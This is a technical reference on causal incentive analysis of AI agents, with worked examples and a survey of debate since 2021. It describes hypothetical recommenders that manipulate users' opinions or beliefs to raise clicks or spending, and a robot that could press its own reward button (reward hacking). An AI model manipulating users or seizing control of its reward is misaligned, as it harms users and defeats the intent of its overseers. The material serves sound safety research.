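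This is a good argument for keeping the flag on opinion when U = A − B, but a much weaker one for keeping it on the sensor, whose value stays at zero under moderate changes in every number. The table compares three cancelled incentives.

| Cancelled incentive | Change of 0.01 | Size of the incentive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| value of information of the sensor, q = 0.05 and e = 0.1 | q rises to 0.06 | 0 |
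| value of information of S, with a charge of 1 per unit in both directions | the charge for predicting too low rises to 1.01 | 0.005 |
| instrumental control incentive on X, U = A − B | the weight on B falls to 0.99 | 0.01 |

Slight changes to the numbers break the two fragile cancellations, but the resulting incentive is small. If the designers know that the weights on A and B are each within 0.01 of 1, the incentive on X is at most 0.02. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the recommender could do to its users for a gain of 0.02, and testing whether the incentive is exactly zero can't determine this. It is therefore more useful to report the largest incentive that plausible values of the numbers allow.

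### Checking a specified model with PyCID

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that can carry out part of this check. The user lists the arrows and marks the decision and utility nodes. For diagrams with a single decision, the library can then apply the graphical criteria for all four incentives.

To get numerical answers, the user adds the possible values of each decision and a function or probability distribution for every other variable. The library can then find an optimal policy and calculate its expected utility, with or without an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value. It can also calculate value of information.

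For the sensor, the graphical test should flag X for any value of q, but the numerical function should return 0 for q = 0.05 and 0.1 for q = 0.2. Fox and colleagues suggest using the library to see how such quantities vary across the parameter space. Doing so here would locate the threshold at q = 0.1. Computer arithmetic can turn an exact zero into a tiny positive number, so the user needs to decide in advance how small a value counts as zero.

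Version 0.2.6 of the library, described in the paper, does not calculate response incentives or instrumental control incentives numerically. Fox and colleagues list both as likely extensions once the library supports structural causal models. The library's current models store the probability of each outcome given a variable's parents, but both definitions also depend on what would have happened to the same user, with the same noise, under a different decision or value.

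To work around this for an instrumental control incentive, an analyst can build a second model with the two copies of the decision from the informal definition. To test A in the model with U = A − B, the analyst must also copy X, so that A receives the altered value and B receives the original. If X has noise, the analyst must add that noise as a separate node that feeds both copies of X.

A variable has an instrumental control incentive only if changing it would change expected utility under every optimal policy, including random ones. Suppose D is rock, paper or scissors, O copies D, and the agent earns 1 if O beats D, −1 if it loses and 0 for a draw. O and D always draw, so every policy is optimal. If the agent always chooses rock, changing O to paper would raise utility from 0 to 1, and a similar change would do the same for the other two fixed choices. But if the agent chooses all three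 equally often, any fixed value of O wins, loses and draws equally often, so expected utility stays at 0. O therefore has no instrumental control incentive, although checking only the three fixed choices would suggest that it does.

PyCID can also generate random diagrams with random probability tables. Fox and colleagues recommend this for estimating average properties or finding counterexamples to a conjecture. A researcher could use it to count how often a flagged variable has zero value of information. The count would depend on how the library draws its tables, and random tables are unlikely to represent a thermostat or a reward correction that someone has tuned to cancel an effect.

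## Influence that the test does not flag: the debate since 2021

When incentives cancel out, the graphical criteria flag an incentive that the agent does not have. Since 2021, researchers have also debated the opposite problem, where an agent changes or responds to a variable for which the criterion flags no incentive. As the first section explained, such cases do not refute soundness, because either the behaviour falls outside the definition of an incentive or the diagram is wrong.

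### Side effects

The redesigned recommender from the first section is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts for a user with the original opinions. Suppose real clicks are U = 0.5D + O, where D is 1 for a political post and 0 for an apolitical one, and O is the user's opinion. Every user starts with opinion 0, and seeing a post sets O = D. The model holds opinion at 0, so it predicts 0.5 clicks for political posts and none for apolitical ones. The recommender therefore always shows political posts and moves every user's opinion from 0 to 1, as it did before the redesign.

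Opinion has no instrumental control incentive here, because predicted clicks stay at 0.5 however opinion changes. Everitt and colleagues say their definition leaves out such side effects, even when every optimal policy has them.

The redesign does help when a post gets more clicks only by changing opinions. One participant in the debate gives the example of a system that picks a chain of five posts. A user follows each link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves. Only 40% of users click the first panda post, but those who do become fond of pandas and follow every later panda link. Five cat posts get 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts get 0.4 × 5 = 2, so a system rewarded for real clicks shows pandas. A predictor that holds the user's original opinion fixed predicts only 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so the redesigned system shows cats.

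### The expensive sword

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argue that the redesign can fail even in cases like this. In their example, a mobile game picks an opponent for each new player to maximise what the player then spends. The player knows that a longsword and the flashier Flaming Poisoning Raging Sword Of Doom are equally good. But after losing to a skilled opponent who carries the flashy sword, the player overrates it and buys one. Suppose a longsword costs 2 and the flashy sword costs 5.

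To remove the incentive to mislead players, the designers reward the system for the spending it would predict if players kept their original rankings of the weapons. Let R be a player's ranking after the match, r₀ the original ranking, and K what the player has learned about how to play. If opponent d teaches the player k_d, the system earns

$$\text{reward}(d) = \mathbb{E}[\text{spending} \mid K = k_d,\ R = r_0].$$

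Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful. Players who faced the longsword kept their original rankings, so their purchases show what the formula should give for both opponents. That value is 2 in each case, and the system gains nothing by misleading anyone.

Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with a mace. Players learn to use a weapon by watching an expert use it, so an opponent with a mace changes both the players' skills and their rankings. The table uses the same prices and shows two rules for predicting spending.

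| Player's skills K | Player's ranking R | Seen in the data? | Spending if it follows R | Spending if it follows K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| longsword | original | yes | 2 | 2 |
| mace | inflated | yes | 5 | 5 |
| mace | original | never | 2 | 5 |

Both rules fit the data perfectly. But the reward for choosing an opponent with a mace depends on the last row, which the system has never seen. If it has learned that spending follows skills, it predicts 5 from the mace and 2 from the longsword. It then matches every new player against an opponent with a mace, as it would have done without the redesign.

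A few exceptions in the data might not help, because players who keep their original ranking after such a match are probably unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is more powerful and buys the mace for its looks. Suppose that 3 players out of 10,000 keep their ranking and 2 of them buy the mace. The system would estimate spending at (5 + 5 + 2) / 3 = 4 and choose the mace for everyone.

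### A new name and an unresolved objection

The working group that developed these incentive concepts agreed that an agent can influence a variable without having a control incentive on it, especially when the variable and the reward are statistically dependent. They replied that their concept captures an agent's instrumental goals, and that controlling a variable can be a subgoal only if the diagram admits the incentive. They renamed "control incentive" to "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear.

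Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect. If two variables carry information about each other, an agent can learn to behave as though it were deliberately manipulating the one the designers tried to protect. The group conceded in reply that there might be subtleties.

A small calculation supports Armstrong. Suppose K and R are both 1 after a match against the mace and 0 after one against the longsword. If the reward is 2 + 3K, only K has an instrumental control incentive, and if it is 2 + 3R, only R does. In both cases, the system chooses the mace and players end up with the same false belief. The new name describes the concept more accurately, but it doesn't make the redesigned system safer. The researchers who proposed the redesign had warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive matters in practice only if no other variable acts as a proxy.

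The designers could also hold the player's skills at their original level when predicting spending. This removes the path through K, but the system can then no longer earn anything by teaching players to enjoy the game. If designers keep removing paths, the system eventually does no better than one that chooses opponents at random.

### Impact incentives

Carey's thesis contains a longer version of the 2021 paper, written with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt. To cover this kind of influence, the longer version adds the concept of an impact incentive, which includes an agent's influence on a variable whether that influence helps the agent earn utility or is only a side effect.

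To say that an agent changes something, we need a baseline for comparison. A simple way to formalise the idea is to pick a baseline decision d₀, such as apolitical posts, and require that every optimal policy change X from its baseline value in at least one circumstance:

$$\text{for every optimal } \pi^* \text{ there is an } \varepsilon \text{ such that } X_{\pi^*}(\varepsilon) \neq X_{d_0}(\varepsilon).$$

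Under this definition, a diagram admits an impact incentive on X if and only if it has directed paths from the decision to both X and a utility node. Unlike the criterion for instrumental control, this doesn't require the path to utility to pass through X.

Both paths are necessary. The decision cannot change X without a path to X, and if it has no path to utility, every policy is optimal, including always choosing d₀, which leaves X at its baseline. If both paths exist, copying the decision forward along them, as in the completeness proof for instrumental control, makes D = 1 the only optimal choice. With 0 as the baseline decision, this changes X from 0 to 1.

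This criterion flags opinion in the redesigned recommender, as it should. It also flags everything else that the posts could affect, even the battery level of the user's phone, so it clears far fewer variables than the test for instrumental control. The result for a specified model also depends on the baseline. If political posts were the baseline, the redesigned recommender would have no impact incentive on opinion, because it would never depart from them.

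### Policies that tie

An agent can also respond to an observation that has no value, as the grade predictor might respond to gender. Everitt and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy ignores such observations. They start with any optimal policy, choose one possible value for the useless observations, and have the agent always act as if it had seen that value. For example, a grade predictor could treat every applicant as a woman and remain just as accurate.

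The proof doesn't exclude other optimal policies. Suppose that half of the students from one high school get an A and half get a B, regardless of gender, and that the predictor earns 1 for each correct grade. Predicting A for the men and B for the women is correct half of the time, and no other rule does better. Men and women from the same school then get different predictions, although gender has no response incentive, and training for accuracy doesn't penalize the difference.

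Some reward functions would remove this tie. If we code the grades as 1 and 0, allow any number as a prediction and penalise squared error, the single best prediction for this school is 0.5 for both men and women.

A designer who wants to rule out unfairness altogether needs a stricter graphical test. Everitt and colleagues cite a result by Matt Kusner and others that a decision can be counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute only if a directed path leads from that attribute to the decision. This test uses the full diagram, including arrows from nonrequisite observations, so it flags gender. Hiding gender from the predictor removes the path without reducing accuracy.

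Whether a system manipulates people can also depend on how it breaks ties between equally rewarded policies. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) describe a recommender whose user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama. The recommender knows which the user prefers, and it can show comedy, drama or something addictive. The user watches anything that is addictive or matches the preference, and the recommender earns 1 if the user watches. It can therefore earn 1 every time, either by showing the genre the user prefers or by always showing addictive content.

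The preference has no response incentive and zero value of information, because the addictive policy ignores it. If the designers removed the addictive option, knowing the preference would raise the recommender's expected utility from 0.5 to 1. While the option remains, an analysis of incentives is not enough to predict which of the two policies training will produce.

In the first version of the sword game, the redesigned matching system expects 2 from either opponent, so it has no reason to choose or avoid the flashy sword. Armstrong and Gorman note that designs of this kind often still permit bad policies and remove only part of the incentive towards them.

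### An actor and its critic

A system with two learning parts can pursue a goal that the single-decision test does not detect in either part. Actor-critic methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, train such a pair. The critic learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly.

Suppose the actor chooses posts, opinion follows them, and the real reward is O − 0.2D. Political posts earn 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and apolitical posts earn 0. The actor never receives this reward. Its utility is the critic's estimate for the posts it chose, which is already fixed when it chooses, so the actor's diagram has no directed path from the posts through opinion to its utility. The critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates. Standard training does not reward the critic for changing what the actor does, so the critic's diagram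 has no path from the estimates to opinion. Under the criterion, neither the actor nor the critic has an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

Yet the pair behaves as though changing opinions were its goal. The table gives the results when we guarantee that every user will have opinion 1, whatever the actor shows.

| Situation | Estimate for apolitical posts | Estimate for political posts | Actor's choice |
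|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary users | 0 | 0.8 | political |
| opinion guaranteed, same critic | 0 | 0.8 | political |
| opinion guaranteed, critic retrained | 1 | 0.8 | apolitical |

If the critic stays the same, the actor keeps showing political posts, as the criterion leads us to expect of an agent with no incentive to influence opinion. Once the critic learns that opinion no longer depends on the posts, the actor stops taking the 0.2 penalty to change opinion. One policy affects the other during training, and neither single-decision diagram has an arrow for this effect. If we draw the pair as one agent that receives the real reward, the diagram contains a path from posts through opinion to reward, and the criterion flags it.

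The redesigned recommender has a similar structure. Its critic is the click predictor, so the predictions must not reflect opinion changes caused by earlier posts. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the predictor on how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. Showing each user only one post would provide such data, but far less of it.

### Diagrams that fit the same data

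A wrong diagram can also hide an incentive, even if it predicts all the data correctly. In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues compare pairs of diagrams that give the same joint distribution under every policy but have different incentives. In one pair, X affects the utility U, but the wrong diagram lacks the arrow X → U.

For example, let X = D and U = 2X − D, where D is 0 or 1. Since X always equals D, utility also equals D. Someone could therefore leave out the arrow from X to U and write U = D, with arrows from D to both X and U.

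| What the analyst does | U in the true model | U in the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| sets D = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sets D = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sets D = 1 and X = 0 | −1 | 1 |
| sets D = 0 and X = 1 | 2 | 0 |

The optimal decision is D = 1 in both models. In the true model, X has an instrumental control incentive, because utility would fall from 1 to −1 if X took the value it would have under D = 0. X also has a value of control of 1, because an agent that could set X directly would choose D = 0 and X = 1 and get a utility of 2. In the wrong model, X has no instrumental control incentive and its value of control is zero. Trying every possible policy would not reveal the mistake, because the models differ only when someone changes X separately from D.

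The other pair reverses an arrow, which can hide a response incentive, as it did for the hidden coin and its two copies. It can also hide value of control. Suppose Y is a fair coin, X copies it, and the agent sees X before it chooses D. The agent earns 1 if D = X and another 1 if X = 1. It earns 1.5 on average, but if it could set Y to 1 it would earn 2, so Y has a value of control of 0.5. If the diagram instead has X → Y, with X as the coin, every probability stays the same, but nothing depends on Y, so the criterion rules out value of control.

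All four diagrams are causal in Heckerman and Shachter's older sense, which constrains causal relationships only downstream of the decision. That is enough for choosing a good decision, but not for the incentive concepts. Everitt and colleagues also report in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model. So for the matching system, one cannot tell from sales records alone whether an incentive applies to the players' skills or to their rankings.

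### Reasons and side effects

The debate about the sword game is partly about what it means for an agent to influence something on purpose. Under Ward and colleagues' formal definition, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good once that outcome was guaranteed anyway.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance pays 10 and the garage is worth 4 to him, so he gains 6. If the payment were guaranteed, he would gain 10 without a fire and only 6 with one, so he would not set it. This means he intends to collect the payment. If the destruction of the car were guaranteed, he would still gain 0 without a fire and 6 with one, so he would still set it. Destroying the car is therefore a side effect.

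To write this formally, let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative, and Y a set of variables. The agent intends the outcomes of Y if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_\pi}]$$

and no smaller set would do. On the right, the agent follows π̂, but the variables in Y keep the values they would have had under π. The full definition also allows the guarantee to apply only in some circumstances.

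Ward and colleagues prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through the outcome variable to its utility, and for any graph with such a path, there is some model in which the agent intends the outcome. In a specified model, an agent can still have one without the other. The table uses three rewards. Under each, political posts are optimal and change opinion from 0 to 1.

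| Reward | Political posts earn | Apolitical posts would earn with opinion guaranteed at 1 | Intends to change opinion? | Instrumental control incentive on opinion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 2D − O | 1 | −1 | no | yes |
| 0.5D | 0.5 | 0 | no | no |

With the reward 2D − O, also used in the first section, the recommender loses a click when opinion changes. Changing opinion therefore cannot be a reason to show political posts, even though opinion has an instrumental control incentive. The last row shows the redesigned recommender, where the change in opinion is a side effect on either account.

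Under the original reward, 0.5D + O, whether the recommender intends to change opinion can depend on how detailed the diagram is. Political posts earn 1.5, while apolitical posts would earn only 1 even if the change in opinion were guaranteed, so changing opinion is not a sufficient reason on its own. Ward and colleagues allow several reasons to count together, as when someone donates to charity to help people, impress friends and pay less tax. If the diagram has a separate variable for the clicks that posts attract directly, guaranteeing both those clicks and the opinion makes apolitical posts worth 1.5, so the recommender intends both. In the original diagram, the direct effect is an arrow rather than a variable. Guaranteeing the total number of clicks would be sufficient without opinion, so the definition does not count the change in opinion as intended. The instrumental control incentive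 is present in both diagrams.

Intention also depends on the policy an agent actually follows, while an instrumental control incentive has to hold for every optimal policy. Ward and colleagues give a behavioural test for intention, which checks whether the agent would change its policy if the outcome were guaranteed. They prove that the test matches their definition if the agent always adapts optimally and changes policy only for a strict gain. The second condition keeps a switch between equally good policies from counting as a sign of intention. In the actor-critic example, the test finds an intention to change opinions if the critic can retrain, but not if it stays fixed.

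Under the main definition, what an agent intends depends on its own model of the world. Suppose the matching system has learned that spending depends on skills. It would then expect only 2 from a longsword match if the inflated ranking were guaranteed, but 5 if the mace skills were guaranteed. It therefore intends to teach players to use a mace, and their false belief about the weapon counts as a side effect. Yet it misleads players just as often as a system that intended to. Designers who want to protect players from that belief need to measure how the system affects players' rankings, whatever it intends.

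## Why a policy short of the optimum may not follow the incentive

All four definitions of an incentive assume optimal behaviour, which training rarely achieves. A system that falls short of the optimum may follow an incentive always, sometimes or never. It may also depend on information that would be useless to an optimal agent.

### What small regret guarantees

A policy ignores an observation X if, whatever else the agent sees, its decision has the same probabilities for every value of X. An agent that could not see X could follow the same policy, so the policy earns at most V* without the arrow from X to D. Therefore

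$$\text{regret}(\pi) = V^*(\text{with } X \to D) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[U] \;\geq\; V^*(\text{with } X \to D) - V^*(\text{without } X \to D).$$

The right-hand side is the value of information of X. Any policy with regret below this value must use X, but a policy with larger regret may or may not use it.

In the earlier sensor example, when W flips 20% of the time, the sensor has a value of 0.1. An agent that ignores the sensor and always follows the coins earns 0.8 instead of 0.9, so its regret is 0.1. An agent that follows the sensor seven times out of eight, and otherwise does the opposite of what the sensor indicates, also earns 0.8. It has the same regret, but it always uses the sensor.

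An agent with a regret of 0.04 must use the sensor, because its utility is at least 0.06 higher than that of any policy that ignores the sensor. Changing one decision can change utility by at most 1, so the agent's choices must differ from those of any such policy at least 6% of the time.

The bound also applies to groups of observations. With two exact copies of a hidden coin, each copy has a value of 0, so the bound for either one alone doesn't show that any policy must use it. But a policy that ignores both copies has a regret of at least 0.5, so a policy with smaller regret must use at least one of them.

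A matching claim holds for control, where the agent may also set X directly. If the agent leaves the function for X unchanged, its regret is at least the value of control. In the gated recommender, the value of control over opinion was 0.5, so an agent that could set opinion and had a regret below 0.5 would have to set it at least some of the time.

Most agents can influence X only through their ordinary decision. For them, the relevant number is the smallest regret of any policy that leaves X at its baseline. Any policy with less regret than this must change X in at least one circumstance. This minimum regret can be very different from the size of the instrumental control incentive. In the table, opinion is O = D, and political posts (D = 1) are optimal under all three rewards.

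| Reward | Size of the instrumental control incentive on opinion | Regret of always showing apolitical posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5D + O | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5D | 0 | 0.5 |
| O − 0.99D | 1 | 0.01 |

With the reward O − 0.99D, a recommender can leave every user's opinion unchanged by giving up only 0.01 of reward, even though the incentive is as large as with 0.5D + O. With the reward 0.5D, opinion has no instrumental control incentive, but a recommender with regret below 0.5 must still change some opinions. Small regret therefore guarantees the kind of influence that impact incentives describe.

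### Nearly random when little is at stake

Many learning systems choose better actions more often without always choosing the best one. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(expected utility / T), where T is a setting called the temperature. With two actions whose expected utilities differ by g, it chooses the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}.$$

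The table uses T = 0.1.

| Payoff gap g | Share of choices that go to the better action | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.5% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.003 |
| 1 | over 99.99% | under 0.0001 |

The regret never exceeds about 0.028, whatever the gap, so the policy is good by that measure. But when the gap is 0.01, its choices are close to a coin toss. A softmax recommender with the reward O − 0.99D would show political posts 52.5% of the time. An observer would need to see about 3,100 independent choices to have an 80% chance of telling this apart from a coin toss at the usual 5% significance level.

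The units of the reward matter too. Multiplying every payoff by 100 changes neither the optimal policy nor which incentives are present. But it widens the gap from 0.01 to 1, so at the same temperature the recommender shows political posts almost every time.

A softmax policy can also respond to information that an optimal policy would ignore. When W flips 5% of the time, the sensor has no value, and the optimal policy always follows the coins. The softmax policy follows them more than 99.99% of the time if the sensor agrees, but only 97.3% of the time if it disagrees, because disagreement narrows the gap in expected earnings between the two guesses. Seeing the sensor lowers the softmax policy's expected earnings from 0.9499 to 0.9486. Everitt and colleagues note that value of information makes sense as a measure only if the agent adapts appropriately to what it can see, which this agent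 doesn't do.

### A useless observation that a simple learner needs

A limited learner can also depend on an observation that the graphical criterion classifies as unnecessary. Suppose an agent sees two fair coins, A and B, along with X, which equals A XOR B. It earns 1 if its decision D equals A XOR B. The reward U depends directly only on A, B and D. Given those three, X is d-separated from U, so the criterion marks X as nonrequisite. An optimal agent earns 1 with or without X, so the value of information of X is 1 − 1 = 0.

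Suppose the learner can now use only linear threshold rules. It multiplies each observation by a weight, adds the results and chooses D = 1 if the total is above a threshold t.

| A | B | Right answer | Choice if A + B > 0.5 | Choice if X > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The rule that uses only the coins is right in three cases out of four and earns 0.75. No choice of weights does better without X. To get the first three rows right, t must be at least 0 and the weight on each coin must be above t. The two weights then add up to more than t, so the rule also gives 1 in the last row, which is wrong. With X, the learner earns 1.

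X adds 0.25 to the reward this learner can earn. The criterion is still sound, because it compares the best of all possible policies, including ones this learner cannot represent. But a designer who removed X as useless would reduce the system's reward by a quarter. Someone who concluded from the graph that the system would not react to a faulty X would also be wrong, since every linear rule that earns 1 responds to X.

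The same limit makes other observations less valuable. An unrestricted agent that sees A gains 0.5 from also seeing B, while the linear learner, without X, gains only 0.25. A neural network with a hidden layer can compute XOR from the coins, so it doesn't need X. Training might still lead it to use X, because a policy that uses X earns the same reward as one that computes XOR from the coins.

### Exploration that misses the profitable action

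A learner may never try the best policy, even if it can represent it. In the previous section's chain of five posts, each about cats or pandas, users follow half of the cat links, and the 40% who click a first panda post follow every later panda link. If that 40% still follow half of the cat links, the average number of clicks is as follows.

| Posts in the chain | Average clicks |
|---|---|
| five cats | 0.97 |
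| one panda, then four cats | 0.78 |
| two pandas, then three cats | 1.15 |
| three pandas, then two cats | 1.50 |
| four pandas, then one cat | 1.80 |
| five pandas | 2 |

When all five posts are cats, replacing any one with a panda reduces clicks. A learner that changes one post at a time and keeps only improvements will therefore stay with cats, with a regret of 1.03. If it picked each post at random and chose a panda 5% of the time, it would start a chain with two pandas only once in 400 attempts. It would then need enough of those attempts to see that they averaged more clicks. There is an instrumental control incentive on users' fondness for pandas whether or not the learner discovers it.

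Some algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every situation and repeatedly updates each estimate using the estimates for the situations that could come next. In the panda chain, it would calculate that the last post is worth 1 click from a user who already likes pandas, the last two are worth 2, and so on. The first panda post is then worth 0.4 × (1 + 4) = 2, so the algorithm chooses pandas.

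In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that the conditions for such proofs fail in the real world. A reward on the other side of the world affects a learner's policy only if the learner finds it, and a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Designers also have good reason to prevent dangerous exploration. Limited exploration can therefore keep a system from following an incentive. But if the system later explores more widely, or happens to try the highly rewarded action, further training can still lead it to follow the incentive.

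### Training that produces a different goal

A policy can also earn the maximum reward throughout training while pursuing something other than reward. Turner discusses a robot whose trainer presses a button to reward it for putting trash in a bin. Suppose the robot succeeds 90% of the time and earns 1 for each success. During training, the button is out of its reach, but later it can press the button itself and earn 1 every time.

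| Policy | Expected reward in training | Expected reward once the button is in reach |
|---|---|---|
| always puts trash away | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| presses the button if it can, otherwise puts trash away | 0.9 | 1 |

Both policies have zero regret in training. Once the robot can reach the button, the diagram has a path from the robot's decision through the button to its reward, and the button has an instrumental control incentive. The robot that always puts trash away does not follow this incentive and has a regret of 0.1.

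Turner argues that training will usually produce something like this robot rather than a "reward optimizer", which would reliably choose reward over doing the task when it could have only one. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. A robot that earns reward by recognising trash and carrying it to a bin gets better at recognising and carrying trash. If its choices have never depended on predictions about the button, training cannot have strengthened computations that use those predictions.

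One objection is that training selects for policies with high reward, and so for policies that aim at reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not make fitness their main goal. A capable robot that wanted trash put away might even avoid the reward button, because pressing it would train the robot to care about the button instead.

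Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a world model to plan with, so it does not cover an agent that explicitly searches for the highest-reward plan. The 2022 essay also leaves open what happens if a language model is first trained on a large body of text and then undergoes reinforcement learning.

Some replies to the essay argue that the gap should narrow as systems become more competent. Paul Christiano says that a policy that understands the world well and picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than one that just tries to complete the task, so training should eventually favour it. He adds that limited exploration would keep a task-focused policy in place only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which he considers an extremely strong condition.

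Steve Byrnes replies that the early stages of training may matter most. If reward and task completion go together in the first examples, the agent may come to want the task, the reward or both. Once it knows enough to recognise situations that would change what it wants, it may avoid them. Richard Ngo makes the related point that an agent may acquire goals other than reward before training has converged.

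Lukas Finnveden distinguishes two kinds of training. In the first, reward matches the task except when the agent seizes control of the reward, and he finds Byrnes's account plausible there. In the second, reward always differs slightly from the task. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes accepts this if other things are equal, but says other features of training, such as a penalty on complicated policies, could outweigh a small advantage in reward.

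The advantage of aiming at reward is smaller when reward and task differ less often. If they differ in 1% of training episodes, and aiming at reward earns 0.2 more in those, the average advantage is 0.002. Christiano's argument holds only if training responds to differences that small. More training and more capable systems make this more likely, but the argument doesn't establish a threshold at which a policy must start to aim at reward.

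The robot's behaviour is an example of misgeneralisation, in which a system generalises in an unintended way from feedback that may be correct. *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, contrasts this with reward hacking, in which a system optimises a badly chosen objective without doing the intended task. The diagram with the button shows a risk of reward hacking, but not whether training will produce a policy that does it.

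### Low regret in many environments

An agent that performs well in one environment may have learned only a habit that happens to work there. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) asks what an agent must know to keep its regret low after many different changes to the environment. The agent is told what has changed but gets no further training. The changes are local interventions and random mixtures of them. A local intervention alters a variable by a fixed rule that does not depend on other variables, such as setting it to a constant or swapping 0 and 1.

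Their first theorem covers agents that are optimal after every such change. For almost all decision problems of the kind they study, one can reconstruct the causal graph and probabilities of all the variables that influence utility from these agents' policies. The proof works by finding the exact mixture of changes at which the optimal decision switches.

Suppose, for example, that a hidden variable Y is 1 with probability 0.7, and the agent earns 1 if its decision D matches Y. The agent sees nothing before deciding, so it chooses 1. Someone then forces Y to 0 with probability m and otherwise leaves it alone. The probability that Y is 1 becomes 0.7(1 − m), and the best decision switches to 0 when that probability falls to 0.5, at m = 0.286. An observer who sees only the agent's decisions can recover the original probability by calculating 0.5 / (1 − 0.286) = 0.7.

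The second theorem covers agents whose regret is at most δ after every change. In the example, such an agent may switch decisions at any point where their expected utilities differ by at most δ, so the observer's estimate is less exact.

| Largest regret δ | Where the agent may switch | Estimate of P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | m = 0.286 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | m from 0.271 to 0.300 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 0.1 | m from 0.214 to 0.357 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

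Richens and Everitt prove that, for small δ, the largest error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to δ. The reconstruction may miss weak causal links. If another variable changed the probability of Y only from 0.69 to 0.70, an agent with a regret of up to 0.02 could act as though that variable had no effect. A third theorem gives the converse, that someone with a slightly wrong causal model can use it to find policies with slightly positive regret, for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

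"Almost all" is less misleading here than it was for value of information, because the theorem also considers changed environments. The sensor is worthless when W flips 5% of the time. But if someone also turns W over in a random 5.6% of cases, the flip rate reaches 10%, and above that rate the optimal policy uses the sensor. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 in every such environment must use the sensor once W flips more than 15% of the time. Between 10% and 15%, the agent may still ignore it.

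Richens and Everitt describe one of the remaining exceptions, a variable that changes only the spread of a payoff and not its average. Nobody could learn about such a variable from the agent's policy.

For the incentives in this reference, the theorems' main restriction is that the decision must not affect any other variable that influences utility. This excludes all the recommenders whose reward depends on users' changed opinions, so the theorems do not directly cover instrumental control incentives on variables like those opinions. Richens and Everitt expect the results to extend to these cases, because the assumption serves mainly to simplify the proofs.

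The theorems also assume low regret and do not show that training will achieve it. In one accompanying example, a system predicts a label from features that the label causes. Data on features and labels may fit either causal direction equally well, so without further data or assumptions the system cannot learn how to adapt to every change.

Low regret across environments would settle part of the disagreement about reward. A robot whose regret for the stated reward stayed below 0.1 would have to press the button at least some of the time once it could reach it. Assuming that a robot has such low regret therefore means assuming that training has already removed the kind of policy Turner expects. That assumption is reasonable for a system that has done well in many environments, including ones where reward and task differ, but not for one that has done well only in training.

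### Replacing the assumption of optimal play

An analyst can include how the agent chooses in the model, rather than treat every departure from the optimum as an error. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) does this with mechanised games, which give each variable an extra parent, called a mechanism, that represents the variable's probability distribution. For a decision, the mechanism is the agent's decision rule. Arrows from other mechanisms into a decision rule mean that the agent may choose its rule in response to those distributions or to other agents' rules.

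A rationality relation describes how the agent makes that choice. Given the other mechanisms, it lists one or more decision rules the agent might adopt. Best response, the usual assumption in game theory, lists the rules with the highest expected utility. Hammond and colleagues point out that a relation could also describe agents that act at random, minimise their own utility or accept any rule within ε of the best.

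The definition of a response incentive could be extended to cover every rule on the list instead of every optimal policy. This goes beyond what Hammond and colleagues define, but it follows from the regret bound. The table applies the extended definition to the sensor at flip rates of 5%, where the sensor is worth 0, and 12%, where it is worth 0.02.

| How the agent chooses its rule | Must it use the sensor at a 5% flip rate? | Must it use the sensor at a 12% flip rate? |
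|---|---|---|
| best response | no | yes |
| any rule within 0.01 of the best | no | yes |
| any rule within 0.05 of the best | no | no |
| softmax, temperature 0.1 | yes | yes |
| at random | no | no |

Changing the relation can also change which arrows between mechanisms are necessary. A mechanism is relevant to a decision rule if changing that mechanism alone can change the list of rules. For best response, Hammond and colleagues prove a sound and complete graphical test. Under this test, a mechanism is relevant if it is d-connected to the agent's downstream utility, given the decision and its observations, or if it is d-connected to the observations themselves.

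The condition on observations matters in their example of a worker who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. The worker may be hard-working or lazy, and knows which. If every worker is hard-working, the plan for what a lazy worker would do never affects expected utility, so any such plan can be part of a best response. If some workers are lazy, a bad plan for them lowers expected utility, so the proportion of lazy workers is relevant to the choice of rule. It stops being relevant if the relation also requires sensible choices in situations that never occur, as in Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance.

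The same is true of the robot that could never reach its button in training. Its policy could specify any behaviour near the button and still earn the maximum training reward, so being optimal in training does not determine what the robot will do once it can reach the button.

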